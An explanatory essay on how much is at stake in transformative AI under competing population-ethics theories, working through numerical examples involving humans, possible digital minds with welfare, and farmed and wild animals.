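# What Is at Stake in Transformative AI, Given Disagreement and Uncertainty in Ethics

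## What does it mean to ask how much is at stake?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. How much its arrival would matter depends partly on facts nobody knows yet, such as how many beings will live afterwards and how well their lives will go. It also depends on ethics, because two people who agreed on those facts could still disagree about whether a world with more happy beings is better than one with fewer. Population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with these disagreements, studies choices that affect who comes into existence and how many. A couple deciding whether to have a child faces such a choice, as does a government setting policy on births. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, add climate change, human extinction and the settlement of space as examples.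 AI is another, since it could change how well existing people live and how many other beings, perhaps including computer systems, live alongside them.

### Transformative AI

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, roughly defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition leaves much to judgement, he added a more detailed test with three alternative conditions. A system would pass if it could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that went on to drive such a transition. It would also pass if it could do the work that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost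 of employing people. Finally, a technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, would pass if it became the main driver of the transition.

This test is looser than the ones for artificial general intelligence, a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and superintelligence, an intellect far beyond humans in nearly every domain. An AI that transformed only a few sciences could count as transformative and be neither. Karnofsky's definitions also leave open whether the systems are conscious, so an AI could transform the world without having a life that goes well or badly for it. The test is still demanding, because Karnofsky chose past revolutions that he believed had permanently changed the nature of civilisation. Muehlhauser (2019) reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition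 misunderstood it.

In 2016 Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. AI is already speeding up its own development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used internal data from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate of the pace is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Figures from OpenAI also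 show acceleration. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the error OpenAI's base models make in predicting unseen material from the company's codebase has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The models' judgement lags behind their performance on well-defined tasks. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). None of this amounts to transformative AI, but a technology that accelerates its own research is close enough to Karnofsky's condition about scientists to make the question of stakes practical.

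### Stakes

On a given moral theory, the stakes of a choice or event are the difference in value between its possible outcomes. If outcomes A and B have values V(A) and V(B), the stakes between them are V(A) − V(B). This definition requires a theory that assigns amounts of value to outcomes as well as ranking them. If we only have a ranking, we can know that A is better than B and C is better than D, but not whether the first difference is a thousand times the second or a thousandth of it.

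It also requires a clear pair of outcomes to compare, and two questions are easy to confuse. One is how much better or worse the world would be with the transition than without it, or after a good transition than after a bad one. The other is how much is at stake in a single decision about the transition, such as whether to pass a law or delay a product. Suppose a good transition is worth 1,000 units more than a bad one, and a safety law would raise the probability of a good one from 60% to 61%. Then the transition has stakes of 1,000 and the law has stakes of 10. Someone can consistently think that transformative AI matters enormously and that a particular decision about it matters little, because the decision barely changes the probability of a good transition.

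Greaves and Ord consider a choice between two options, which they call Risky and Safe. Risky slightly raises the welfare of people alive now but carries some probability of extinction, in which case no later generations exist. Safe leaves things as they are. Suppose Risky would give ten billion living people 0.1 units of welfare each, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a trillion future lives, each worth 10 units. If every life counts, Risky gains 1 billion units for the living and loses 10 billion in expectation. If only the living count, it gains 1 billion and loses nothing. Both calculations use the same facts and probabilities, so the difference comes entirely from the theory of value.

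### Welfare and the theories that rank populations

Welfare is how well a life goes for the being who lives it. A welfare subject is a being whose life can go well or badly for it, and a digital mind is a computer system that is, or might be, a welfare subject. On the scale in this section, lives worth living are above zero, lives not worth living are below zero, and a life that is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it is at zero. Figures like 4 or 10 are a simplification, since nobody can measure lifetime welfare that precisely, but some such figures are needed to state what the theories imply.

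A population axiology is a theory that ranks outcomes as better or worse when they differ in who exists and how many exist. Greaves and Ord distinguish it from a theory of what people ought to do. Someone can think that an outcome with more welfare is better and also that duties or rights forbid some ways of bringing it about.

Let N be the number of welfare subjects who ever live in an outcome, and Q their average lifetime welfare. On the total view, the value V of the outcome is the sum of everyone's welfare, so V = Q × N. On the average view, V = Q. The two views always agree on how to rank outcomes with the same population size, but they can disagree when the sizes differ.

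The critical-level view modifies the total view by measuring each life's welfare against a fixed level α. A new life adds value by the amount its welfare exceeds α, or subtracts value by the amount it falls short, so V = (Q − α) × N, where Q is average welfare and N is the number of lives. The two views are the same when α is zero. If α is 5, adding a life at welfare 4 makes the outcome worse by one unit, even though that life is worth living.

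Variable-value views lie between the total and average views. Extra lives add less and less value as the population grows, so V = Q × g(N), where Q is average wellbeing, N is population size, and g rises with N but levels off towards a ceiling. Such a view behaves much like the total view while the population is small, but once g has nearly reached its ceiling, only changes in the average can make much difference. Thomas Hurka proposed this formula in 1983, along with a variant in which the average also has diminishing returns.

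Person-affecting views instead evaluate outcomes by how they affect particular people. Jan Narveson's 1973 slogan was that making people happy is good, but making happy people is morally neutral. Greaves and Ord formalise two versions. On presentism, only people who exist now or existed in the past count. On necessitarianism, only people who will exist whichever option one takes count, including those not yet born. In both versions, V is the sum of welfare among the people who count.

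### One transition, several verdicts

Suppose ten billion humans live at welfare 10 before the transition. AI raises their welfare to 12. It also leads to the creation of 90 billion digital minds, each at welfare 4, perhaps by copying a few programs many times. The example leaves out everyone who has already died to keep the arithmetic short, although the average view properly includes them.

To apply the variable-value view, we have to choose a specific function g. We can use g(N) = K × N ÷ (K + N), which has the right shape and a ceiling of K. The table shows it for two values of K.

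| View | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total (billions of units) | 100 | 480 | +380 |
| Average (units per life) | 10 | 4.8 | −5.2 |
| Critical level of 5 (billions) | 50 | −20 | −70 |
| Variable value, ceiling of 10 billion (billions) | 50 | 43.6 | −6.4 |
| Variable value, ceiling of 100 billion (billions) | 90.9 | 240 | +149.1 |
| Person-affecting, existing humans only (billions) | 100 | 120 | +20 |

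So the same event is a large improvement, a modest one or a serious loss, depending on the view. We can compare the signs of the changes, which conflict, but we can't safely compare their sizes across rows. A unit on the average view is not the same as a unit on the total view, and a common scale would need its own defence.

They are also sensitive to details that few people have firm opinions about. On the critical-level view, the transition is an improvement if α is below about 4.2 and a loss if it is above. On the variable-value view, the result switches between improvement and loss when the ceiling is near 13.7 billion lives. If digital minds are not welfare subjects, the views agree, because the only remaining change is the humans' gain from 10 to 12, which is an improvement on every view in the table.

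Presentism and necessitarianism give the same figure here because the ten billion humans are alive now and exist either way, but the two theories can disagree about later decisions. Suppose 90 billion digital minds are going to exist whatever anyone does, and a policy adopted beforehand would raise their welfare from 4 to 5. A presentist assigns the policy no value, while a necessitarian assigns it 90 billion units because the minds will now exist either way and therefore count. That is more than four times the value the necessitarian assigned to the whole transition. On a theory like this, a decision within the transition can have higher stakes than the transition itself.

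### The trouble with every theory

The conflict between these theories matters because none of them is clearly right. All of them have implications that most people find hard to accept, and the most famous is the total view's, which Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. His 1984 formulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) reproduces, is roughly that for any population of at least ten billion people, all living very well, one can imagine a much larger population that would be better, other things equal, even though each life in it is only just worth living. The total view implies this because it ranks populations by their total welfare. Ten billion people at welfare 10 have 100 billion units in total, and two trillion people at welfare 0.1 have 200 billion.

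Rejecting the total view does not solve the problem, because Parfit also reached the conclusion by an argument that does not assume that view. The argument starts with ten billion people at welfare 10. Ten billion more are then added at welfare 6, and since their existence harms no one, it is hard to see how this makes things worse. If all twenty billion were instead at 8.5, the total would be higher (170 billion against 160 billion), the average would be higher (8.5 against 8), and there would be no inequality, so this looks like an improvement. If "better than" works like an ordinary ranking, a population of twenty billion at 8.5 is therefore better than one of ten billion at 10. Repeating these steps leads to the conclusion that a vast population with welfare just above zero is better still. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, therefore treat it as a problem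 for every moral theory on which welfare matters at all, at least when other things are equal, and not only for utilitarianism.

The other views block this argument, but they can imply that it is better to add miserable lives than good ones. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion. Suppose we start again with the ten billion humans at welfare 10, and the only options are to add one billion beings with miserable lives, at −5, or the 90 billion digital minds at 4. Adding the miserable beings lowers the average to 8.6, while adding the digital minds lowers it to 4.6. With a critical level of 5, the miserable lives subtract 10 billion units and the good lives subtract 90 billion. Adding the miserable beings is therefore better on both views, and also on the variable-value view with a ceiling of 10 billion.

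The person-affecting formulas avoid it only by ignoring the added beings. The transition is then worth 20 billion units whether the 90 billion minds flourish at 40 or suffer at −40, which is hard to believe. Many people drawn to such views respond that creating miserable lives is bad, although creating happy ones is not good. But this asymmetry implies that a world in which nearly everyone has an excellent life and a few have terrible ones is worse than an empty world.

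Impossibility theorems show that this pattern is general. Each proves that no axiology can meet all of a set of conditions that individually seem hard to deny, such as that adding miserable lives is never better than adding good ones. Arrhenius (2000) proved one in his doctoral thesis. Many of these theorems included avoidance of the Repugnant Conclusion among their conditions, so anyone willing to accept that conclusion could avoid the impossibility. Arrhenius (2011), in *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics*, replaced that condition with a weaker and more plausible one, so that accepting the Repugnant Conclusion is no longer enough. Greaves (2017), in *Population axiology*, concludes that choosing an axiology seems to come down to choosing which intuition one is least unwilling to give up.

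In *Some Possibilities in Population Axiology* (2018), Thomas argues that Arrhenius's proofs fall short of their goal. Some philosophers also hold lexical views, on which enough welfare of a higher kind outweighs any amount of a lower kind. They escape the older proofs by denying that a finite series of small steps leads from a wonderful life down to a mediocre one. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology*, Thornley reworked the proofs for risky prospects, in which an act might lead to any of several populations, and found that lexical views then violate at least one condition as well. He accepts the total view, including the Repugnant Conclusion, because he thinks the alternatives are worse. Someone who finds a different condition easier to give up can do so without contradicting the theorems.

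### Moral uncertainty

Moral uncertainty means having some confidence in each of several conflicting moral theories. Philosophers call the degree of confidence a credence and measure it from 0 to 1. Moral uncertainty differs from uncertainty about the facts, since a person could know exactly how many digital minds a transition would create, and how well each would live, and still not know whether creating them was an improvement. Greaves and Ord think that, given the theorems, any honest enquirer has to be uncertain about population axiology. They add that more philosophical work may reduce this uncertainty, but it will take time, and many decisions will have to be made before it is done. They also say that the methods they study for one uncertain person could apply to a group whose members disagree. Their favoured method, the rule of expected moral value, multiplies the value each theory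 assigns to an option by one's credence in that theory and adds up the results.

Some questions can be answered without such a rule because the theories already agree. Greaves and Ord point out that the average view might favour human survival after all, if living standards keep rising and each new generation pulls up the average. The example with digital minds can work the same way. If the 90 billion minds live at welfare 11 instead of 4, total welfare rises by 1,010 billion, the average rises from 10 to 11.1, value with a critical level of 5 rises from 50 billion to 610 billion, and existing people gain 20 billion as before. Every view counts this transition as an improvement, but they differ greatly about its size. If a unit of welfare for a living human has the same value on the total and person-affecting views, the gain on the person-affecting views is about a fiftieth of the gain on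 the total view.

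## How could AI change total and average welfare?

AI can change how many beings with welfare ever live, how long they live, and how well their lives go. A being's lifetime welfare is roughly the length of its life multiplied by the average rate at which it gains welfare, and total welfare is the sum across all beings. For humans, AI would mostly affect the length and quality of lives. For digital minds, it would also determine how many lives there are, and that number can become very large. Total welfare also includes animals, whose numbers AI could change through farming.

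### Human lives

Suppose again that ten billion humans each have welfare 10, now from living 80 years and gaining 0.125 units a year. Better medicine could raise each person's welfare to 12 by extending their lives to 96 years at the same annual rate. Better health or greater wealth could do the same by raising the rate to 0.15 over 80 years. Either way, total welfare rises by 20 billion units and average welfare by 2.

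Longer lives have a different effect if the planet can support only so many people at once. Suppose it has room for ten billion people at a time over 800 years. Doubling lifespans from 80 to 160 years then halves the number of people who live in that period, from 100 billion to 50 billion. If each person has 0.125 units of welfare a year, the total stays at 1,000 billion units, but the average doubles from 10 to 20. With a critical level of 5, value rises from 500 billion to 750 billion. Life extension that reduces births in this way therefore adds nothing on the total view, but a good deal on the average and critical-level views.

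AI could also make human lives worse by taking away people's income. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) describe how this could happen. If companies keep building digital workers until an extra one earns only what it costs to run, wages fall towards that cost, which may be too little to keep a human alive. People who own property or receive transfers could still live well, so the effect on human welfare depends heavily on who gets the income.

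The effect of losing control is harder to quantify, because people who no longer decide how the world is run might live well or badly. If they lived badly, they would have lost the means to correct it. The effect of a catastrophe is easier to calculate. If the ten billion people all die halfway through their lives, they lose 5 units of welfare each, or 50 billion in total. If they live out their lives but leave no successors, and 100 billion people at welfare 10 would otherwise have followed, total welfare is 1,000 billion lower and average welfare does not change.

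### Copying, speed and design

Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. The idea goes back to Robert Nozick's 1974 "utility monster", an imagined creature that gains more from any sacrifice than others lose by it. Derek Parfit found it difficult to imagine a life millions of times better than the best human life, but not to imagine a population millions of times larger. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could surpass humans in numbers and in several other ways.

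Digital minds could multiply quickly because anyone with the hardware can copy software exactly and in little time. Population growth that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of a lifetime. Digital minds may also need fewer resources than humans, since they do not need housing or food and do not fall ill. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life for the same energy. This growth can raise total welfare enormously even if no digital mind has a better life than a human, so average welfare may fall while the total rises.

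Running a digital mind faster, by contrast, increases that mind's own welfare. Computer chips switch millions of times faster than human neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that humanlike digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware. On their account, a mind that fits a thousand subjective years into one calendar year would gain a thousand years' worth of wellbeing. Running a mind faster takes more hardware, and each further increase in speed becomes more expensive as the technology nears its limits. Minds that already exist could benefit from being run faster, so this gain counts even on person-affecting views.

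The remaining routes involve designing minds for welfare, and they depend on what welfare consists of. If it consists of pleasure, designers could remove the boredom and tolerance that reduce human enjoyment. They might also create pleasures more intense than any human can feel. Shulman and Bostrom give an evolutionary reason to think such pleasures are possible. An animal can lose all its chances to reproduce within moments, for instance by staying in a fire, but no single meal or mating improves those chances nearly as much. Natural selection would therefore tend to make the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, and designers would not have to copy that imbalance.

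If welfare consists of getting what one wants, designers could create minds with desires that are very easy to satisfy, such as the desire that at least fourteen stars exist. Many philosophers would not count satisfying such a preference as welfare. Shulman and Bostrom reply that digital minds could instead want friendship, knowledge and achievement, and get them in virtual reality using few resources. Superhumanly strong preferences are more problematic, because standard utility theory defines the strength of a preference only relative to the same agent's other preferences. On theories on which welfare consists of several goods, digital minds might exceed humans in knowledge, moral virtue or the depth and number of their friendships.

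Shulman and Bostrom argue that having so many routes makes it more likely that at least one will work. That seems right if we already accept that computer systems can have welfare, since copying and cheap upkeep only extend what software does today. But every route depends on that premise, so if it is false, they all fail, however many there are.

People who can design AI systems for high welfare could also design them for low welfare. In *AI Wellbeing*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) built inputs that push a model's functional wellbeing extremely low. Functional wellbeing means states that work like wellbeing in the system, whether or not it feels anything. They trained some of these inputs to check that their measure worked, and recommended against scaling up such work by default.

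### What experts expect

The most detailed forecasts come from *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), which surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The survey defined a digital mind narrowly, as a computer system capable of subjective experience, with a capacity for welfare at least roughly as high as a typical human's.

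The median respondent thought it 90% likely that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% likely that someone will eventually create one. The median probability that this would happen by 2025 was 4.5%. It rose to 20% for 2030, 40% for 2040 and 50% for 2050, and reached 65% for the end of the century. For 2040, the median was 50.5% among researchers on digital minds but 15% among forecasters, though there were only seven forecasters.

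Caviola and Saad asked how long it would take for digital minds' combined welfare capacity, meaning how much they can be benefited or harmed, to match that of a given number of humans. Respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, which the median respondent considered less likely than not. The median answers were five years to match one billion humans and ten years to match one trillion. The averages were far longer, at 89 and 498 years, even excluding those who answered "never". If there were ten billion humans when digital minds matched one trillion, digital minds would have about 99% of the combined capacity. The survey did not ask what share of all welfare they would have.

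A large capacity for welfare could mean a great deal of happiness or suffering. Caviola and Saad asked respondents to forecast digital minds' collective welfare ten years after the first digital mind, on a seven-point scale from strongly negative to strongly positive, with 4 as neutral. The median forecast was 5 and the mean was 4.4. About a fifth of those who answered expected collective welfare to be negative. Optimists thought that developers might design systems to be happy, or that happier systems might work better. Pessimists mentioned neglect, monotonous work and suffering during training. Most respondents doubted that super-beneficiaries would contribute much within the decade, with a median estimate of 7.5% of digital welfare. Caviola and Saad defined super-beneficiaries as minds with over 1,000 times a human's welfare capacity, so this figure excludes minds of ordinary capacity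 that are very cheap to run, which Shulman and Bostrom would count as super-beneficiaries.

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important. Other surveys give some sense of how much this matters. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) reports that a survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public found median estimates of a 25–30% chance that AI would have subjective experience by 2034. These estimates are close to Caviola and Saad's figures, though their survey set a higher bar by requiring a humanlike capacity for welfare. People who attend consciousness conferences appear more sceptical. Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers asked 247 of them which groups include some conscious members. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reports that 6% selected current AI systems and 39% selected future ones,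 though the question had no option for people who were undecided.

Few of the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) commented on AI welfare, and they disagreed. One called the creation of sentient AI "absurdly unlikely", while another considered catastrophically bad decisions about AI welfare reasonably likely in the 2030s.

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) estimates the number of digital minds without trying to settle which systems are conscious. It counts systems that show enough of five observable traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. It uses two methods, one based on the uses people might have for such systems and the other on the supply of computer chips. Together they suggest hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s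 and billions by 2050, with a 95% interval that covers several orders of magnitude.

Shiller's numbers are much lower than a trillion human equivalents within a decade, even though his definition is looser. He assumes that people will build digital minds to serve existing human needs, and he expects demand to run out before computing power does. Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents were imagining minds that replicate themselves, or AI that speeds up the whole economy. Shiller's expected number, unlike his median, also depends mostly on unlikely scenarios with huge numbers of simulated beings or digital office workers, so those scenarios matter to anyone who cares about expected total welfare.

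### Could an AI system have welfare at all?

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will have morally significant interests by around 2035. They might have such interests because they are conscious, meaning that they have subjective experiences, or because they are robust agents, meaning that they can pursue goals using states such as beliefs, desires and intentions. The argument from consciousness requires that consciousness is enough for a being to matter morally, that some kind of computation is enough for consciousness, and that near-future AI systems will perform that computation. The argument from robust agency requires three parallel claims about agency.

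The most doubtful step in the first route is computational functionalism, the hypothesis that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever the system is made of. Long and colleagues consider it neither clearly correct nor clearly incorrect. If it is true, researchers can look for candidate computations in AI systems. Global workspace theory, for example, associates consciousness with a system that gathers information from many specialised modules and broadcasts it back to all of them. Long and colleagues found no clear barrier to building such features with current methods. If consciousness instead requires something like living cells, today's computers may lack it however capable they become.

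Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in a paper also called *AI Wellbeing*, defend a version of the second route that applies to systems that already exist. They discuss language agents, which combine a language model with a memory, goals and a planning process. In a simulated town called Smallville, one such agent had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, on most theories of desire, a state that guides behaviour in this way is a desire, whether or not the agent feels anything. If satisfying desires is good for whoever has them, the agent has welfare. Many people will reject the step from desire to welfare. Caviola and Saad's respondents gave a median probability of only 10% to welfare without subjective experience, though many said they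 had hardly thought about the question.

Researchers have started to examine AI systems for evidence of consciousness. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) combines 13 perspectives on consciousness with expert judgements about 206 possible indicators. The evidence counts against consciousness in the language models of 2024, though not decisively, and much less strongly than it does for ELIZA, a simple early chatbot. In the same analysis, the evidence strongly favours consciousness in chickens. The evidence for consciousness may be stronger in more recent AI systems. The overview *the state of ai consciousness research* describes forthcoming work by Berg and Butlin in which a coding agent scores only a little below fish and bees on properties drawn from six theories of consciousness. How much such a score reveals about consciousness depends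 on how accurate those theories are.

According to *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026), there are hundreds of theories of consciousness and no consensus, and applying any one of them to a language model requires subjective choices that leave it hardly clearer whether the model is conscious. *The New AI Consciousness Paper* points out that one prominent set of indicators covers only computational theories, so meeting every indicator would prove little to someone who thinks consciousness depends on physical substance.

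Behaviour is hard to interpret too, because language models learn from human writing and can imitate signs of feeling. In one experiment that the same overview describes, models gave up points in a game to avoid options labelled as painful, and gave up more when the stated pain was greater. Researchers treat such trade-offs in animals as evidence of feeling, but a model could also make them by following what people write about pain. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) found some agreement between what models said they preferred and what they chose, but the models' responses were generally inconsistent when the prompts changed. This uncertainty makes it hard to defend a probability of AI welfare near zero or near one.

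### Putting the probability into the sum

Suppose someone is 90% confident that consciousness is enough for a being to matter morally, 50% confident that some computation is enough for consciousness, and 50% confident that the AI systems in question will perform it. If each figure assumes that the previous claims are true, the probability that these systems matter by the consciousness route is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 22.5%. Long and colleagues multiply only the two factual steps in their own example, putting each at 30–50%, and get 9–25%. The 22.5% figure also includes some moral uncertainty, because the 90% is confidence in a moral claim.

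On the total view, this probability discounts the digital minds' expected welfare. In the transition from ten billion humans at welfare level 10 to ten billion humans at 12 and 90 billion digital minds at 4, the digital minds add 360 billion units if they are welfare subjects and nothing if they are not. At a probability of 22.5%, their expected contribution is 81 billion. Adding the humans' gain of 20 billion makes the transition worth 101 billion units in expectation, compared with 380 billion if the digital minds certainly have welfare.

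A discount of this kind gives the wrong answer on the average view. The average after the transition is 4.8 if the digital minds are welfare subjects and 12 if they are not, so its expected value is 0.225 × 4.8 + 0.775 × 12, or about 10.4, slightly better than the 10 before the transition. Counting each digital mind as 22.5% of a welfare subject would instead give an average of about 6.6 and make the transition look like a clear loss. With a critical level of 5, expected value falls slightly, from 50 billion to 49.75 billion.

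These expected values also don't show how much is uncertain. If the 90 billion minds are copies of a few programs, probably either all or none of them are welfare subjects. The expected 81 billion units then come from a 22.5% chance of 360 billion and a 77.5% chance of zero.

### Where one life ends and another begins

So far we have assumed that we know how many digital minds there are. Suppose either one mind runs for 1,000 hours or 1,000 copies run for one hour each, and every hour is worth 0.01 units. Total welfare is 10 units in both cases. Average lifetime welfare is 10 for the single mind and 0.01 for the copies. With a critical level of 5, the single mind adds 5 units, while the copies subtract 4,990 because each one falls 4.99 short.

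The same thing happens to the whole transition if we keep the digital minds' 360 billion units fixed and change only how we divide them into lives.

| Case | Digital lives | Welfare of each | Total (billions) | Average | Critical level of 5 (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transition | 0 | – | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| A thousandth as many lives | 90 million | 4,000 | 480 | 47.6 | 430 |
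| Original count | 90 billion | 4 | 480 | 4.8 | −20 |
| A thousand times as many lives | 90 trillion | 0.004 | 480 | 0.005 | −449,570 |

According to the average and critical-level views, the transition is a great improvement under the first way of counting and a loss under the other two. The total view gives the same answer under all three.

The welfare subject might be the trained model, a single running instance of it, or a persona that reappears across many conversations, and there is no agreed way to choose between these options. Shiller notes that one model on one cluster of chips might supply conversation for a hundred virtual friends, and he counts a hundred minds because that is how many the users meet. Shulman and Bostrom add that an exact copy of a mind might be a new person or the same person running twice. Caviola and Saad considered giving their respondents a rule for telling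 minds apart but could not find a suitable one. They judged that most answers would not depend much on it, which is reasonable for questions about combined welfare capacity but not for questions about the average.

Commercial pressure could make the lives of digital minds very short. Shulman and Bostrom expect companies to have an economic incentive to delete outdated minds and replace them with newer ones that earn more on the same hardware. If death is bad in itself, or if dying young seriously deprives a mind that could have lived much longer, this turnover would reduce total welfare. Accounting for how long minds run can also change which group is largest in a forecast. When Shiller weights digital minds by the hours they run and by how strongly they show his five traits, the group typically forecast to be largest changes from briefly active characters in simulations and games to virtual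 friends and robot pets.

We could avoid the problem by measuring welfare per hour instead of per life. For example, a critical level of 0.005 units an hour gives the single mind and the thousand copies the same value of 5 units. But measuring welfare this way implies that replacing a person every hour with someone new would be no worse than letting one person live on, if the hours went equally well. Anyone who holds a critical-level view because they care about whole lives would find that hard to accept.

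## Which animals and which beings beyond Earth could be affected?

Animals vastly outnumber humans, and AI could change how many of them live and how well they fare. If AI also makes it practical to settle other star systems, it could affect animals taken from Earth, digital minds running in those systems, and anything that already lives there.

### How many animals there are

Farmers slaughtered about 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. That was 1.85% more than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87%. The great majority were chickens. Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare* notes that most farmed land animals live in factory farms. Fish are harder to count because official statistics record their weight instead of their number. Fishcount's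 *Numbers of farmed fish slaughtered each year* estimates the 2022 total at 130 billion farmed fish, with a range of 86 to 180 billion.

These figures count deaths per year, not the number of animals alive at any moment. A chicken raised for meat may live six weeks, so one place in a shed can hold eight or nine chickens in succession over a year. As with short-lived digital minds, this turnover matters mainly on the average and critical-level views. The table gives rough numbers of animals alive at one time, excluding insects and other invertebrates.

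| Group | Alive at one time |
|---|---|
| Humans | 8 billion |
| Farmed land animals (2007) | 24 billion |
| Farmed fish (2015) | 73–180 billion |
| Wild birds | 50 billion |
| Wild bats and rodents | 81 billion |
| Wild reptiles | 100 billion–100 trillion |
| Wild amphibians | 100 billion–100 trillion |
| Wild fish | 10 trillion–1,000 trillion |

The figures for farmed land animals, reptiles, amphibians and wild fish come from Reducing Suffering's *How many wild animals are there*, which extrapolates many of its wild totals from a few local surveys. These wild totals may be too high, since biologists tend to study places where animals are plentiful. The bird figure is the median estimate in *Global abundance estimates for 9,700 bird species*; the mean is far higher, at 428 billion. The count of bats and rodents comes from a team whose work is described in Scientific American's *All of humanity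 weighs six times as much as all wild mammals*. Despite the uncertainty, wild fish probably outnumber humans by more than a thousand to one.

### Weighing one species against another

Few people believe that a sardine and a human should count equally, as they do in a head count. One alternative is to weight each animal by its welfare range, the difference between the best and worst welfare it can have at a given time, with the human range set at 1. *Rethink Priorities' Welfare Range Estimates* (Fischer, 2023) gives median figures of 0.332 for chickens, 0.089 for carp and 0.056 for salmon. These figures account for the chance that a species feels nothing, and are based on the assumption that welfare consists of pleasure and pain. They are very uncertain, with estimates for chickens running from 0.002 to 0.869.

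We can use these weights to compare animals with the humans in the earlier examples, who gain 0.125 units of welfare a year. Suppose that farmed chickens' lives are as bad, relative to their capacity, as those human lives are good. With a weight of 0.332, the roughly 18 billion chickens alive at one time then lose about 0.74 billion units a year. Raising ten billion humans from 0.125 to 0.15 units a year gains 0.25 billion. On the total view, ending chicken farming would therefore be worth about three times as much as that improvement in human lives. With a weight of 0.002, it would be worth less than 2% as much as the improvement.

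Reducing Suffering suggests a cruder method, which weights each animal by the square root of its brain size and uses body mass where brain data are missing. Fish outnumber humans about 100,000 to 1 on the highest estimate and outweigh them in total about 12 to 1, so the method makes fish collectively about 1,100 times as important as humans. For wild mammals, the result depends heavily on the population estimate. If there are 100 small land mammals for every human, the method makes them collectively three times as important as humanity. With the newer estimates for bats and rodents, it makes those two groups only about a fifth as important as humanity.

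However we weight animals, we still need to know whether their lives are good or bad. Eckerström Liedholm, a strategy researcher at the nonprofit Wild Animal Initiative, is very uncertain about this for wild animals but thinks it somewhat more likely than not that their lives contain more bad than good overall. Someone who expected the good and bad to balance exactly would assign zero expected value to changing the number of wild animals. They would still have a strong reason to find out more before anyone made such a change permanent.

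### How AI could help or harm animals

AI could end most animal farming by making substitutes cheaper than meat. Raising a whole animal to eat parts of it is inefficient, and AI might help researchers grow meat from cells at a lower cost. But AI could also make farming cheaper and harsher. *What could AI mean for animals?* describes two possibilities for the animals that remain on farms: robots might attend to their every need, or AI might remove the last practical limits on how badly farmers can treat them.

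In the longer run, the case for substitutes looks stronger. Lizka and West (2025), in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, compare farmed animals to the oxen that tractors replaced and the messenger pigeons that the telegraph replaced. They expect some technology to outcompete farmed animals eventually, perhaps one that nobody has thought of yet. Farming could still continue out of nostalgia or because the law protects it. The US Department of Agriculture, for example, is instructed to buy surplus farm products, which can keep production profitable when demand is too low. If AI systems enforced rules like that indefinitely, factory farming could continue even after demand for meat ended.

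People also disagree about how well today's politics predicts the future of animal farming. Some animal advocates argue that farm lobbies are behind bans on cultivated meat and would fight harder if it became a serious competitor. *The future will be weirder than that* argues that there is no obvious way for the politics of 2026 to still matter after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. This is a fair objection to confident forecasts that farming will continue, but it applies equally to confident forecasts that cheap substitutes will outcompete it.

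Market forces help wild animals less because nobody breeds them for profit. *How should we adapt animal advocacy to near-term AGI?* suggests that AI could make it possible to prevent painful diseases in whole wild populations. It also warns that the people directing such systems may prefer to leave nature as it is, and that wide access to AGI would give careless or cruel people new ways to kill animals they find inconvenient. Lizka and West expect wild animals to be the most likely source of animal suffering after a transformation, because people would probably keep animals for sentimental reasons once the animals had no economic use.

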